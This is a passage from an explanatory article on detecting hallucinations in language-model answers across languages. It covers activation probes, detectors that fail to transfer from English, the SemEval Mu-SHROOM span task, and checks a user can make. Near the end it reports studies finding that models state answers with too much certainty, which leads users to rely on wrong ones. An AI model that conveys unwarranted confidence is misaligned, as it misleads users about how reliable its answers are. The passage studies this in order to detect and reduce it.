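| Humanities | 66 | 42 | 79 | 62 | 58 | 53 |

Accuracy on capitals fell by 49 points, while the classifier's AUROC fell by only five. The researchers conclude that a shortage of training text reduces the performance of detectors much less than that of the models.

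This holds for the factual questions but not for the multiple-choice ones. A useless detector still has an AUROC of 50, so AUROC has less room to fall than accuracy does on an open question. Guessing on a question with four options gives 25% accuracy. In the humanities, the models' lead over guessing shrank from 41 points in English to 17 in Bengali, and the classifier's lead over chance shrank from 29 to 12, a loss of about 59% in both cases. SelfCheckGPT was already so close to chance on these questions in English that its score could not fall much further.

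Some of the fall in accuracy also comes from how the answers were marked. A program counted an answer as right only if it contained the reference answer exactly, and foreign names often have several spellings in Hindi, Bengali or Urdu. A human reader checked 50 of Llama 70B's Bengali answers about capitals and agreed with the program on 82% of them. If all the disagreements were right answers with a different spelling, the model's accuracy would be 55% instead of 37%, still far below its 86% in English.

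### Doubt that the wording doesn't show

On factual questions, then, a model's activations can reveal that a Bengali answer is probably wrong even when its text gives no sign of this. The model's probabilities also change. When Mistral 24B began its answer to a question about a capital, the entropy of its first token averaged 0.325 in English and 1.762 in Urdu. A user sees only the chosen word. (In this experiment the models couldn't have expressed doubt anyway, because the prompt told them to write nothing except a brief answer.)

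Asking a model for a confidence score doesn't reliably reveal its uncertainty. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) asked Qwen3 8B short factual questions and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 100 in the language of the question. In Japanese, it got 12% of the answers right with a calibration error of 72%, which implies an average stated confidence of roughly 84%. In Spanish, it got more answers right (18%), but the implied average confidence was lower, at about 77%.

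The model's stated scores had an AUROC of 67 in Japanese. A probe of the model's activations, trained on marked Japanese answers, reached 87. The activations evidently contained much better information about the model's errors than the stated scores did.

This information may not reflect the model's own uncertainty, since a classifier could score well just by learning that questions about small counties are hard. Kyriakou and colleagues also trained probes that read only the model's state before it began to answer. In French, these reached an AUROC of 73, compared with 82 for probes that read the state after the answer. Much of the signal may therefore come from the question, though the answer adds some.

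### A detector trained in one language

Training a classifier requires answers that someone has marked as right or wrong, and most of these are likely to be in English. Datta and colleagues therefore tested whether a classifier trained on English answers works in other languages. The table shows its average AUROC on questions about capitals (this version read the output of the model's attention component, so the figures differ slightly from those above):

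| Language of the training answers | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
| English only | 62 | 54 | 56 | 52 |
| All five languages | 72 | 68 | 71 | 67 |

The detector trained on English was barely better than chance on Urdu answers. A detector trained on Urdu answers worked, so the information needed to identify unreliable answers was present, but the English-trained detector had failed to generalise. Adding examples in the target language fixed this almost completely.

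Datta and colleagues suggest that right and wrong answers may be as easy to separate in Urdu as in English, but only with a different rule for Urdu. *Fair Fact-Checking* proposes something similar for true and false claims.

Kyriakou and colleagues found better transfer between languages. They trained a probe only on French answers from Qwen3 8B and tested it on five other languages. On one set of questions, its AUROC was 82 in Spanish, 80 in Russian, 73 in Polish, 70 in English and 64 in Japanese. On another set, it was between 72 and 75 in all five.

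The results of the two studies of transfer may differ partly because the studies used different layers. Datta and colleagues read only the last layer, where the model is choosing words in the output language. The French probe combined all the layers, and its performance fell most when the middle ones were removed. Zhou and colleagues also found that earlier layers can work better. In Llama 3, which has 32 layers, calibration in many languages was best at a layer from 24 onwards and got worse towards the end, while in English it was best at the last layer. But the two studies of transfer also used different languages, and none of Kyriakou and colleagues' six has as little training text as Bengali or Urdu.

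On the first set of questions in Japanese, even the French probe had an AUROC of only 64, compared with 81 for the average probability of the answer's own tokens, which requires no training. But those probabilities were badly calibrated, so a user could rank answers with them but not estimate how likely each one was to be right.

### Marking the false words

These detectors judge a whole answer, but a long answer may contain a single false date. In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition in the SemEval series of language-processing contests, teams had to identify the exact stretches of text that were hallucinated. The competition covered 14 languages, including Arabic, Basque, Czech, Farsi and Finnish, and 43 teams submitted 2,618 sets of results.

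Human annotators had marked the false stretches of text for comparison, and they often disagreed. If a sentence gives Toronto as Canada's capital, one annotator might mark only the name and another the whole claim. A detector's score therefore depends partly on which annotators' marking habits it matches.

*MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) describes the system that came first in Arabic and Basque. One language model marks suspicious stretches of text and three others vote on them, in imitation of the human procedure. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) starts from SelfCheckGPT but adds outside information, because SelfCheckGPT relies on the model's own knowledge.

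Hong and colleagues report an average overlap score of 0.531. The score is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If annotators mark ten characters and a system marks eight, including six of those ten, the score is 6 / 12, or 0.5. Their system ranked high in the competition, so even good systems often marked too much or too little.

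### What a user can check

Most users have no hallucination detector and have to judge an answer by its wording. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models expressed too much certainty in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the risk that users would rely on wrong answers remained high in all five languages. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces the overconfident wording to preference tuning, because the people who compared answers for it were biased against expressions of uncertainty. That study covered only English and recruited its participants in the United States.

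Someone who can't read the language can't judge an answer by its wording. An aid worker with a Bengali leaflet can still see whether it is blank, repeats itself or uses the wrong script, and can compare its numbers with the English original. Using a tool to translate the leaflet back into English should also expose any passage unrelated to the original. This is less reliable for small errors, because the tool may smooth over a clumsy or ambiguous sentence or add its own mistakes. It also can't show whether a Bengali reader would find the text natural or recognize a warning as a warning.

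For a factual question, the user can ask again in a language they read and compare the answers. *MKA* (2025) automates this by translating the question into several related languages, translating the model's answers back and using their agreement to decide whether the model should abstain. For Irion County, the comparison would have shown a conflict between Mertzon and Albemarle, but it wouldn't have shown which was right. English isn't always the safer choice, since some models placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in the right country only when asked in Arabic.

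Agreement between answers is only limited evidence that they are right. SelfCheckGPT, which measures this agreement, has an AUROC of 66 on Bengali questions about capitals, meaning that it would rate a right answer above a wrong one only about two times in three. A user who needs to be sure still has to find a trustworthy source or someone who reads Bengali.
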